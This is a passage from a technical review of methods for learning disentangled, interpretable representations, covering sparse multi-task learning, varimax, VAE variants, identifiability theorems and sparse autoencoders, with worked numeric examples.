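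With uncorrelated factors, the Lasso method scored 0.99, compared with 0.63 for a representation learned without any penalty. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, the Lasso method still scored 0.96, while the best ridge version scored 0.79. Adding independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes on which the dimensions are statistically independent, worked much less well when the factors were strongly correlated. Except at very strong penalties, all the methods learned representations linearly equivalent to the true factors, so the difference in scores came almost entirely from the axes.

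The Lasso method still worked when some of its assumptions were violated. The score stayed reasonably high when tasks used the factors only in three fixed pairs. When every task used all six factors, the method did worse than ridge regression, but it did almost as well as before when many weights were small and none was exactly zero, which is probably closer to real tasks.

These results depend on a program that generated both the images and the sparse labels. The reported comparisons also use the penalty strength that worked best, which was chosen with the help of the known factors. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't use accuracy on held-out data to choose the strength, for the same reason that they can't use it to find the axes. Someone working with photographs of real apples would need another way to choose it.

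The experiment on real photographs used *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark for learning new categories from few examples. Each task had five categories with five training images each, and the encoder output 16,000 dimensions. The sparse classifier matched the dense one's accuracy up to a sparsity level of about 30%, then lost accuracy. Different tasks reused many of the same dimensions. Since nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, the experiment measured only accuracy and sparsity. The theorem doesn't directly cover this version of the method.

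### Psychologists' earlier version of the problem

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1930s. Suppose a thousand students answer 50 exam questions, and two numbers per student account for most of the differences in their answers. Factor analysis finds such numbers, but rotating the two axes they are measured along gives new numbers that approximate the answers equally well. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) recounts how statisticians concluded that the individual axes couldn't mean anything. Anderson and Rubin had proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

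Louis Thurstone, one of the founders of factor analysis, wanted each axis to be a "scientifically meaningful category". He proposed rotating the axes until as many entries as possible in the table of factor values were zero, and called the result simple structure. He wrote that the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". One of his five criteria was that for every pair of factors, several rows of the table should have a zero for one factor but not for the other. This closely resembles Lachapelle and colleagues' requirement that some tasks use one factor without the other.

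Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the results from scatter plots. If the points formed two streaks running out from the centre, he turned the axes to lie along them. If the points filled a disc evenly, he thought the analyst would remain "unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", unless some interpretation seemed right.

In 1958, Henry Kaiser turned the search into a calculation called varimax. It picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared entries in each column, added up over the columns:

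Σₖ [ mean over i of rᵢₖ⁴ − (mean over i of rᵢₖ²)² ],

where rᵢₖ is the entry in row i for factor k after rotation. In the standard setting the second term is the same for every rotation, so varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers. Fourth powers reward concentration. A row with entries (2, 0) adds 16 to the sum, while the same row rotated to (√2, √2) adds only 8.

Rohe and Zeng prove that this calculation can recover true factors, up to their order and sign, if the factors are independent and leptokurtic, which roughly means that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. The objection from 1956 doesn't apply to such factors, because independent variables must be Gaussian for their joint distribution to look the same after every rotation. They also show that any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. So when Thurstone searched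 for zeros, he was unknowingly checking whether the data could determine the axes. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain, the main components formed clear streaks, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

The proof still requires the factors to be independent, and size and redness are not independent in ripening apples. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same assumptions for a step-by-step variant that is faster to analyse, and describes the meaning of varimax as a long-standing controversy.

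Rohe and Zeng quote several textbooks which report that rotated factors are often easier to interpret, and analysts have kept using rotation for decades despite the theoretical objections. This is some evidence that rotation helps people understand the factors, but it rests on the impressions of experts who already had the results and were looking for names. An analyst may call one axis "linguistic intelligence" because the questions with high values on it involve words, but the calculation doesn't test whether that name is right or whether another analyst would choose it.

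### Newer ways to rule out rotations

Using sparse tasks to choose the axes requires many sets of labels. Recent work has looked for other features of the data or the network that change when the axes rotate. Some such feature is necessary because unlabelled data can't identify the factors without further assumptions.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) chooses the axes by using which factors affect which parts of the input. It starts from a network that learns by predicting the representation of one moment from that of another, without rebuilding the image. If the factors are independent and Gaussian, this training can recover them up to a rotation, but the distribution of the dimensions is the same for every rotation, so it can't identify the right one. But suppose position affects one set of observed variables and colour affects another. The rotated dimensions (position + colour)/√2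 and (position − colour)/√2 would each affect both sets. The method therefore picks the rotation with the fewest links between dimensions and observed variables.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same variables and their effects don't cancel exactly. The sets of affected variables may overlap, and one may contain another. The method needs no labels and works on a trained network. The condition could still fail for ordinary photographs. An apple's size and tilt both move its outline, so across a large collection they may affect the same pixels. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for a related method, which penalises the links between the dimensions and the image that a network rebuilds from them.

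Restricting the values a dimension can take also helps. Even if size and tilt are never negative, (s − t)/√2 is negative whenever tilt exceeds size, so a network with only non-negative outputs can't use this rotation. Zhou and Klindt prove that non-negative outputs, combined with a preference for small values, give each dimension a single factor. The proof assumes that the factors are non-negative and follow a particular sparse distribution, and that there are exactly as many dimensions as factors. In their simulations, every network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map, but only those with non-negative outputs and sparse factors also found the right axes, and they did so slowly. Zhou and Klindt also present a result on recovering sparse factors from a mixture by dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

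For factors that are categories, such as an apple's variety, the restriction can be stricter. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, divide the dimensions into groups and let only the strongest dimension in each group output 1, while the others output 0. They prove that a network which perfectly solves enough varied linear tasks must devote each group to one factor and each dimension to one category. The tasks don't have to be sparse, because mixing the categories would generally produce values other than 0 and 1. Perfect solutions are hard to reach, however. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, only three of five training runs reached one.

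If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, ICA can choose the axes after training, much as varimax does. Nelson and colleagues applied it to an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and rebuilds them, and matched some of the best specialised methods on artificial benchmarks. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this makes the dimensions nearly the same across training runs. They need a further assumption about how the data arose to show that the dimensions are also the true factors. Stable dimensions are useful to someone interpreting a model even if they aren't the true factors, because the names given to them still apply after retraining, but people may be unable to name some of them.

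### From recovered axes to human concepts

Under the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, training recovers the axes on which the tasks are sparse, so the choice of tasks determines what each axis represents. If every buyer's price depends on either ripeness or the thickness of the wax, training will tend to give each its own dimension, even if a grower would recognise only ripeness. The mathematics treats both dimensions alike because it doesn't include what people can recognise. The link to human understanding comes from assuming that people have concepts for the factors that matter separately for prediction.

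Sparse weights might also help people by shortening the sum, but a short sum doesn't help readers who can't tell what its dimensions mean. For 3D Shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues changed one factor of an image at a time and plotted how each learned dimension responded. The plots confirmed that the representations with high scores were well separated. To find out whether people understood the dimensions, the researchers would have had to show them to people who didn't already know the six factors.

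## Learning disentangled dimensions from data

The sparse-task method needs many sets of labels, but much of the earlier research on disentanglement tried to use none. Researchers trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress each input into a distribution over z and to rebuild the input from that distribution. They changed the VAE's objective, hoping that each dimension would follow one factor.

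### The variational autoencoder

A VAE processes a photograph of an apple in three steps:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each dimension.
2. The program draws a random value of each zᵢ from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns these values back into an image.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average over all images of

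E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given a noisy z, assigns a high probability to the original image. The second term compares q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with p(z), a fixed distribution called the prior, which usually consists of independent standard bell curves. The KL divergence between them is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. For one dimension it equals

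½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every apple, the dimension's penalty is zero, but its values are only noise. If it outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a particular apple, z is precise enough to be useful and the penalty is about 3.8. A dimension therefore carries information only if it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty. After training, researchers usually use the means μ as the representation, so a linear predictor would receive these rather than the random samples.

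### What raising β does

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which strengthens the penalty on the information its dimensions carry about each input. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) trained a β-VAE with ten dimensions on 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares. They examined it with latent traversals, rows of generated images in which one dimension changes and the others stay fixed. At β = 4, separate dimensions followed horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two more encoded rotation together, roughly as a sine and a cosine, and the other five carried almost no information. No dimension was devoted to shape. At β = 0, the dimensions were entangled.

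The prior is the same in every direction, so it can't explain why the axes lined up with the factors. The encoder's noise can help explain the alignment, because the encoder sets it separately for each dimension. Suppose a small error in position spoils many more pixels than a small error in tilt. If each factor has its own dimension, the encoder can represent position precisely and tilt less precisely. If both dimensions mix the two factors, both must be fairly precise, which increases the training penalty. Training therefore favors separating factors that differ in their effect on the image, but doesn't guarantee it. Higgins and colleagues also describe the alignment with human intuition as very common but not guaranteed.

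Disentanglement rose with β at first, then fell because z could no longer carry enough information when β was high. Higgins and colleagues also found that well-disentangled models often produced blurry images and that the sharpest images often came from entangled models, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to disentanglement.

The blur matters if a predictor needs the lost detail. A small bruise covers few pixels, so a network with a high β may leave it out of z even though the bruise lowers the apple's price. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, similarly warn that settings that work for images may discard much of the signal in tables of data, which usually contain less redundancy.

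### Penalising dependence between dimensions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the data, is the sum of three parts:

- **Information:** how much z reveals about which image it came from.
- **Total correlation:** how far the dimensions are from being statistically independent of each other.
- **Dimension-wise KL:** how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior.

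The β-VAE penalises all three more heavily, including the information that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE applies the extra weight only to the total correlation:

reconstruction − information − β × total correlation − dimension-wise KL.

For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0 when ρ = 0 and 0.51 when ρ = 0.8. In general, total correlation depends on the distribution of z over the whole data set, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from small batches during training.

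On artificial shapes and faces, the β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off between disentanglement and fit to the data than the β-VAE. On images of chairs, both methods learned dimensions for viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest, and the β-TCVAE also learned dimensions for material and for leg rotation on swivel chairs. Results varied between runs, and although the β-TCVAE had the highest median score, about half of its runs could perform poorly.

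### Scoring a representation against known factors

To compare these methods, researchers needed a score. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which is based on how much a dimension zⱼ reduces the uncertainty about a factor vₖ. This reduction is their mutual information, I(zⱼ; vₖ). For each factor, the score subtracts the second-highest value among the dimensions from the highest, and divides by H(vₖ), the factor's total uncertainty:

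MIG = average over k of [ highest I(zⱼ; vₖ) − second-highest I(zⱼ; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ).

If one dimension supplies 90% of the information about diameter and the next best supplies 10%, the gap for diameter is 0.8. If two dimensions supply equal amounts, as after a 45-degree rotation, the gap is 0.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that researchers calculate together. They train a model to predict each factor from the dimensions and record how important each dimension was. For the disentanglement score, they convert each dimension's importances into shares pᵢₖ that add up to 1 over the K factors, and compute

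1 − H(pᵢ) / log K,

where H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The result is 1 if the dimension matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. With three factors and shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, it is 0.70. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important dimensions.

The mutual information gap (MIG) is large when one dimension is much more informative about a factor than any other dimension is, whereas DCI disentanglement is high when each dimension is informative about only one factor. If the two rotation dimensions of Higgins and colleagues are equally informative about rotation, the gap for rotation is 0, but DCI disentanglement needn't penalise them, because neither mixes in another factor. A person reading a predictor's weights could call both dimensions "rotation" but would have to interpret their weights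 together.

Both measures need the true factor values for many images, which artificial data supply and photographs of real apples don't.

### The impossibility theorem

Low total correlation isn't enough to establish disentanglement. For example, if size and tilt are independent Gaussians with equal variances, then (size + tilt)/√2 and (size − tilt)/√2 are also independent Gaussians, so both pairs have zero total correlation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, Gaussian or not, infinitely many reversible functions mix every factor into every new dimension and leave the joint distribution unchanged.

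They construct such a function explicitly. Suppose size and tilt are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an apple has size 0.8 and tilt 0.5.

1. Replace each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. This gives 0.84 and 0.
2. Rotate the axes, here by taking the sum and the difference of the two numbers and dividing each by √2. This gives 0.60 and 0.60.
3. Convert each result back into a percentile. This gives 0.72 and 0.72.

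After the first step the factors are independent standard Gaussians, and they remain so after the rotation. The last step makes them evenly spread again and keeps them independent. Over all apples, the new pair therefore has the same distribution as the original pair, but each new value fully mixes the two original factors. For example, if the tilt rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the size stays the same, both new values change, from (0.72, 0.72) to (0.88, 0.50).

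Suppose one decoder draws apples from size and tilt, and a second decoder first undoes the three steps and then draws the apple in the same way. If each decoder's inputs are sampled from its own prior, the two produce the same images with the same probabilities. No number of unlabelled photographs can therefore show which set of latent variables is the true one, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

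ICA can recover independent non-Gaussian factors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because ICA assumes that the factors are mixed linearly. The first and third steps of the construction above make the mixing non-linear, so uniformly distributed factors are no easier to recover than Gaussian ones.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that helps. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this requires a model that favours a specific set of solutions and data for which those solutions match the true factors. The β-VAE's success on simple shapes is therefore compatible with the theorem. The network favoured certain solutions, partly because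 of its noise, and they matched the true factors of those images. We can't tell from unlabelled images of apples whether the solutions it favours would also match the true factors of apples.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested such preferences in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, on seven artificial or controlled data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each. This produced more than 12,000 models, which they scored with six measures, including MIG and DCI disentanglement.

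On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. Settings chosen on one data set also transferred poorly to another, doing at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the measure changed too. Even when only the starting point changed, the figure was 80.7%.

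Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of z less dependent on each other in the random samples, as intended, but more dependent in the means. One method was an exception because it penalised correlation between the means directly. Since the linear predictor uses the means, a low total correlation during training doesn't ensure that its inputs are uncorrelated, which would make its weights easy to read.

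Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result because their models often weren't well disentangled. They didn't test interpretability, but named it as a promising area to look for benefits of disentanglement.

After the study, researchers who claimed disentanglement had to explain how someone who didn't know the underlying factors would find their best run. Until then, they could use known factors to pick the best of several runs and present it without that explanation.

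### Agreement between training runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which compares the runs with each other. As *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) describes it, the user trains between 5 and 50 models with the same settings but different starting weights. UDR compares the representations of every pair, allowing for differences in the order and sign of the dimensions, and gives each model the median of its similarity scores. Repeating this for several settings shows which gives the most consistent results.

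UDR needs no known factors, but it needs many training runs. It assumes that disentangled representations resemble each other and that entangled ones differ. Entangled ones should differ because factors can be mixed in many ways and networks tend to learn different mixtures. In a test on 5,400 models and three data sets, UDR often ranked models more accurately than measures that use the known factors.

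Different runs can agree with each other without matching the true factors. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and a match with the true factors structural identifiability. UDR measures the first as evidence of the second. This inference fails if every run makes the same mistake. For example, if large apples in the data are nearly always red, every network may merge size and redness into one dimension, and they will all get high UDR scores.

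Even when the runs agree, the agreement can be hard to see because, as Lang and colleagues point out, the dimensions change order between runs. Dimension 3 in one model may correspond to dimension 7 in the next. They match up the dimensions before combining results, and then calculate an index of how cleanly different dimensions affect different input features. The index doesn't use the true factors, but it agreed well with measures that do. They describe it only as a stand-in for those measures.

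Nelson and colleagues use ICA to make an ordinary autoencoder's dimensions consistent. They show that this also recovers the true factors if the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and both its decoder and the process that generated the data roughly preserve distances. A process that moves a white square across a black background preserves distances, for instance, because each small step changes the same number of pixels.

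These assumptions rule out the construction in the impossibility theorem. For factors that aren't Gaussian, the construction bends the axes, so the second decoder would stretch some distances more than others. For Gaussian factors with equal variances, the construction is a rotation, which preserves distances, so excluding it requires the assumption that the factors aren't Gaussian.

On four benchmarks, Nelson and colleagues measured how close each dimension came to encoding only one factor. The average score was 0.39 for the plain autoencoder, 0.65 for the autoencoder after ICA, 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.58 for the β-TCVAE. On a second score, for whether each factor appeared in only one dimension, ICA reached 0.40, the β-VAE 0.55 and the β-TCVAE 0.59. They used the known factors to select the best settings for each method, so a user without those factors may not get these results.

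They also applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, where nobody has a list of the true factors. For all six genes tested, the new axes helped a classifier detect, in held-out batches of images, whether the gene had been altered. A random rotation did less well, so the choice of axes mattered. This shows that the dimensions were useful, but not that they matched real factors or that a biologist could name them.

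### Pairs of images and extra labels

Another response to the theorem is to collect pairs of images that share a known concept, such as two animals of the same species. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses such pairs to train a reversible network that translates an existing representation into blocks of dimensions, with one block for each concept and another for everything that the pairs don't cover. For each pair, training encourages similar values in the block for the shared concept and unrelated values in the other blocks.

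Pairs help because they show which changes belong together. In the theorem's fully mixed representation, every dimension depends on every factor. Two images that share only a species would therefore generally differ in all dimensions, and the objective would penalize the representation for this. This approach assumes that someone has already decided which concepts matter and can supply suitable pairs. Esser and colleagues reduce the work by letting a user draw two sketches, one with round lines and one with angular lines, which are then used to restyle the training images.

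However, each concept occupies a whole block of dimensions. In one autoencoder for coloured digits, their method assigned 12 dimensions to the digit and 19 to the colour. A linear predictor on these dimensions would have 19 weights for colour, and separating the blocks doesn't give any single weight a meaning.

Labels for the factors can also make it possible to identify them. Proxy labels, which describe other variables that carry information about the factors, are sometimes enough, as in the work on watch designs described later.

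### CLAP: learning factors from the labels to be predicted

Taeb and colleagues developed CLAP (concept learning and prediction) for the common case where a hospital has X-rays and diagnoses but no labels for the factors. CLAP assumes that a disease affects some core factors, such as the shape of the heart or lungs, while other factors, such as the type of scanner, affect the image but are unrelated to the disease. It also assumes that the core factors are independent Gaussians among patients with the same diagnoses, though their means and variances may differ between diagnoses.

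The objective has two main parts and a penalty:

L(CLAP) = L(prediction) + L(concepts) − λρ.

The prediction part is a VAE with a simple classifier attached:

L(prediction) = E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_core)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where y is the diagnosis. This encoder receives only the image, so a doctor can use it for new patients. On its own, this part can predict as well as possible with mixed dimensions, because the classifier's weights can undo a linear mixture.

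The concept part has a second encoder, which receives the diagnosis as well as the image, and a separate prior for each diagnosis:

L(concepts) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z|y) ).

Both parts use the same decoder, which determines what each value of z looks like, so the two encoders have to use the dimensions in the same way. The penalty ρ limits the number of dimensions in use. It also ties the classifier to the decoder, so that a dimension that affects the prediction also visibly affects the image.

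According to Lemma 1 of the paper, maximising the concept part recovers the core factors, up to order and scale, if the variance of every core factor changes between two diagnoses, each by a different ratio. The lemma also assumes unlimited data, images without noise, the correct number of dimensions, and a continuous decoder that maps different z's to different images. Another theorem covers the full objective and allows spare dimensions, which the penalty removes.

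A small example shows why the ratios matter. Suppose that heart shape h and lung shape l both have a variance of 1 under diagnosis A, but variances of 2 and 3 under diagnosis B. An encoder that outputs (h + l)/√2 and (h − l)/√2 has uncorrelated dimensions under A, but under B their covariance is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. This violates the assumption that the dimensions are independent within each diagnosis, so the objective penalizes the mixture. If both variances had doubled, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the objective would not have penalized the mixture.

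This reasoning excludes linear mixtures, but the proof has a gap for nonlinear ones. It relies on a lemma that any continuous, invertible function that maps Gaussians to Gaussians must be linear. For a counterexample, take a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and rotate each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This function is nonlinear but leaves the distribution unchanged. With two factors and only two diagnoses, a similar twist along ellipses can preserve both distributions, so the lemma can fail as stated. Adding diagnoses with sufficiently different means and variances excludes such twists, because one function would have to preserve all the distributions. The theory therefore supports recovery when many varied labels shift the factors, but not when there are only two label values.

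Taeb and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the number of labels matters. They tested CLAP on three standard image collections with known factors (MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB), using yes-or-no labels based on factors such as an object's shape, size and colour. Accuracy was above 99% on all three. Taeb and colleagues checked the traversals by eye, and each predictive dimension appeared to change one true factor. Several factors changed together in one traversal when they used only the prediction part of CLAP, and recovery was also worse when they used a single label instead of several.

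On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels per image, CLAP was 90.3% accurate and a competing VAE 89.8%. In the competitor's traversals, features of the heart and lungs changed together, while CLAP appeared to have separate dimensions for heart shape and lung shape. The lung dimension had more weight in predicting infiltration, a build-up of dense substances in the lungs, than in predicting a collapsed lung. This difference is medically plausible, but the true factors behind these X-rays are unknown and the changes in the traversals were subtle. The study didn't test whether doctors who saw the traversals would agree on the dimensions' names.

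### When factors are correlated

Many of these methods reward independent dimensions, which causes trouble when the true factors are correlated. Suppose that size s and redness r, both standardised Gaussians, have a correlation of 0.8 because apples grow and redden as they ripen. A representation with one dimension for each has a total correlation of 0.51. The alternative

u = s, v = (r − 0.8s)/0.6

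has a total correlation of 0, so the β-TCVAE penalty favours it over the true factors. In a traversal of u, v stays fixed, which means that redness must rise by 0.8 for every unit of size. The row of generated apples would grow larger and redder together.

Esser and colleagues show the same kind of leak in photographs of celebrities. They trained a version of their network without image pairs, using an objective that favours independent dimensions. They then subtracted the average representation of faces without beards from that of faces with beards to get a "beard" direction, and moved four faces along it. In three of the four, the apparent gender changed as the beard grew. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs. Averaging alone would produce such a leak, because the two groups differ in gender as well as in beards. If a linear predictor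 gave this direction a large weight, a reader who took it to mean "beard" could easily miss that the model was responding to gender.

It is sometimes unclear what the right factors are. Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE on a drawn "amoeba" whose four arms changed length in linked pairs. The network used one main dimension for each pair. This summarizes the images efficiently, but a person might well have chosen four factors, one for each arm.

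Unrelated features can share a dimension too. Chen and colleagues report 15 attributes for their β-TCVAE on celebrity faces, and two of them, moustaches and glasses, share a dimension, with one in each direction. If someone traversed it only in the moustache direction, it would appear to encode only moustaches.

Models can sometimes disentangle factors that are correlated. Chen and colleagues trained models on artificial faces in which some combinations of two pose angles were up to four times as common as others. Some runs still separated the angles, but a smaller share did than with balanced data. CLAP allows factors to be correlated overall as long as they are independent within each label. For example, if apples were labeled by grade of ripeness, size and redness could both increase from grade to grade, but among apples of the same grade, larger ones couldn't tend to be redder.

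## Sparse features taken from large neural networks

The methods described so far train a new encoder and try to make its dimensions readable from the start. A newer approach takes a network already trained for another purpose, such as a language model, and makes its activations (the numbers its neurons output for a given input) readable. A second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), represents these activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a linear predictor takes those features as inputs. Other researchers keep the neurons and make only the network's final layer sparse. Later experiments tested this alternative with people.

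### More features than neurons

Single neurons often make poor inputs because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across several neurons, and the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose that a network with two neurons detects three things in photographs of apples: a sticker (z₁), a leaf (z₂) and a wormhole (z₃). Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

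sticker → (1, 0), leaf → (−0.5, 0.87), wormhole → (−0.5, −0.87).

The neurons then output

a₁ = z₁ − 0.5·z₂ − 0.5·z₃ and a₂ = 0.87·z₂ − 0.87·z₃,

so neither has a single meaning. Most apples have at most one of the three things, and the overlap then causes no confusion. But an apple with all three gives (0, 0), exactly like an apple with none.

Superposition also restricts a linear predictor that uses the neurons. The three directions add up to zero, so the effects of a sticker, a leaf and a wormhole on the predicted price must add up to zero. If a wormhole lowers the prediction by 20 cents, the other two must together raise it by 20 cents, even if no buyer cares about them. A predictor with one input per feature can use the weights 0, 0 and −20. In a large network the directions can be nearly perpendicular, which makes these side effects smaller.

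In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of addition in a real image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture with both. The same happened with photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the sum matched clearly better than a baseline for the activations (p < 0.00001), but not for the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). They also point out that adding directions alone gives the same result for a blue triangle beside a red square as for a red triangle beside a blue square, because both scenes have the same four features.

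### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W·a + b) and â = D·z + c,

where a is the list of activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ·(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations, and the second is the Lasso penalty from earlier, applied to the features instead of to a predictor's weights. The number of features m can be much larger than the number of neurons. Training usually holds each column of D at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and enlarging D.

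The penalty also shrinks features that are present. If one feature has a true strength of 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each input.

In the apple example, the encoder can use the three directions as detectors. An apple with only a sticker has activations (1, 0), the detectors give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into the correct features (1, 0, 0). An apple with a sticker and a leaf has activations (0.5, 0.87), and the features come out as (0.5, 0.5, 0), half their true strength. Changing the weights can't fix this for every pair. To be right when either a leaf or a wormhole is also present, the sticker detector would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions, which is impossible in a plane.

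A slower method could run a separate search for each apple, looking for the non-negative strengths that explain its activations with the smallest total. It would find the correct (1, 1, 0). Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery because their encoders are too simple, and report that more complex encoders recover the features better. They suggest that this shortfall might explain why two SAEs trained on the same network don't always find the same features.

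### When the features are the true factors

A layer's activations can represent more factors than it has neurons if few factors are active at once. In compressed sensing, if at most K of N factors are active, they can usually be recovered when the number of neurons exceeds a constant times K·log(N/K). For a million factors with 50 active at a time, this is about 500 neurons times the constant. This result assumes that the factors' directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them from the activations.

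Zhou and Klindt connect this to how networks learn. They consider a classifier whose labels depend on the factors only through some linear combinations, such as a₁ and a₂ above. There may be fewer combinations than factors. If the encoder has at least one dimension per combination, the relevant part of an ideal encoder is linear in the factors, as explained earlier, and preserves all the information in the combinations. Suppose also that at most k factors are ever active at once, and that no two different lists of factor values with at most k active produce the same combinations. Then only one such list fits the network's representation, and it contains the true factor values.

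The apple example meets the second condition for k = 1, because no two of the three directions lie on one line. It fails the condition for k = 2 if strengths can be negative, because a sticker and a leaf together give the same activations as a wormhole with a strength of −1. When there are fewer dimensions than combinations, an SAE can no longer rely on the factors' directions adding up.

In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse method trained with access to the true factors recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which like an SAE is trained without the true factors, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with them when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. The network's representation therefore contained the factors, but they were harder to recover without labels.

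Zhou and Klindt could test the theory only indirectly on real networks, because nobody knows their true factors. If networks recover real factors, a neuron with a clear meaning in one network should have a close match in another. They scored the neurons of four image networks with an automatic measure of interpretability, and in all twelve ordered pairs of networks, higher-scoring neurons had closer matches. The pattern was weaker in language models, and in recordings from two monkeys it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Shared biases could also produce similar neurons across networks. Zhou and Klindt regard the assumption that a true list of sparse factors exists as the largest gap between their theory and real data.

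### Low loss does not identify concepts

Outside such conditions, a well-trained SAE may not have found the concepts that generated the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many sparse dictionaries can reach a similar training loss, so a low loss doesn't show which one is right.

The objective can even favour the wrong features. Suppose that "red" and "large" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that an apple has both with strength 1. Using one feature for each reconstructs the apple's activations with a penalty of 2λ. A single "large and red" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs them equally well with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. An SAE with room for a third feature can therefore lower its loss by adding this combination. Its "large" feature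 then stays at zero for large red apples, so a predictor's weight on "large" has no effect for them, which someone reading the weights would not expect.

Training settings matter too. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on small language models that had learned from sentences generated by known grammars. They replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model's output was still grammatical. For a simple English grammar, an average of 92% of outputs were grammatical with top-k SAEs and no normalisation, but only 0.4% were when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. SAEs with the Lasso penalty scored about 1% or less. Top-k SAEs also had more interpretable features, including one for each part of speech.

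Joshi and colleagues propose using data that rule out the wrong dictionaries. One method they describe, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between paired inputs in which some concepts have changed. It provably recovers each concept if the pairs vary the concepts enough, but it can't separate concepts that always change together, such as sentiment and topic in some datasets.

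### SAE features against ordinary probes

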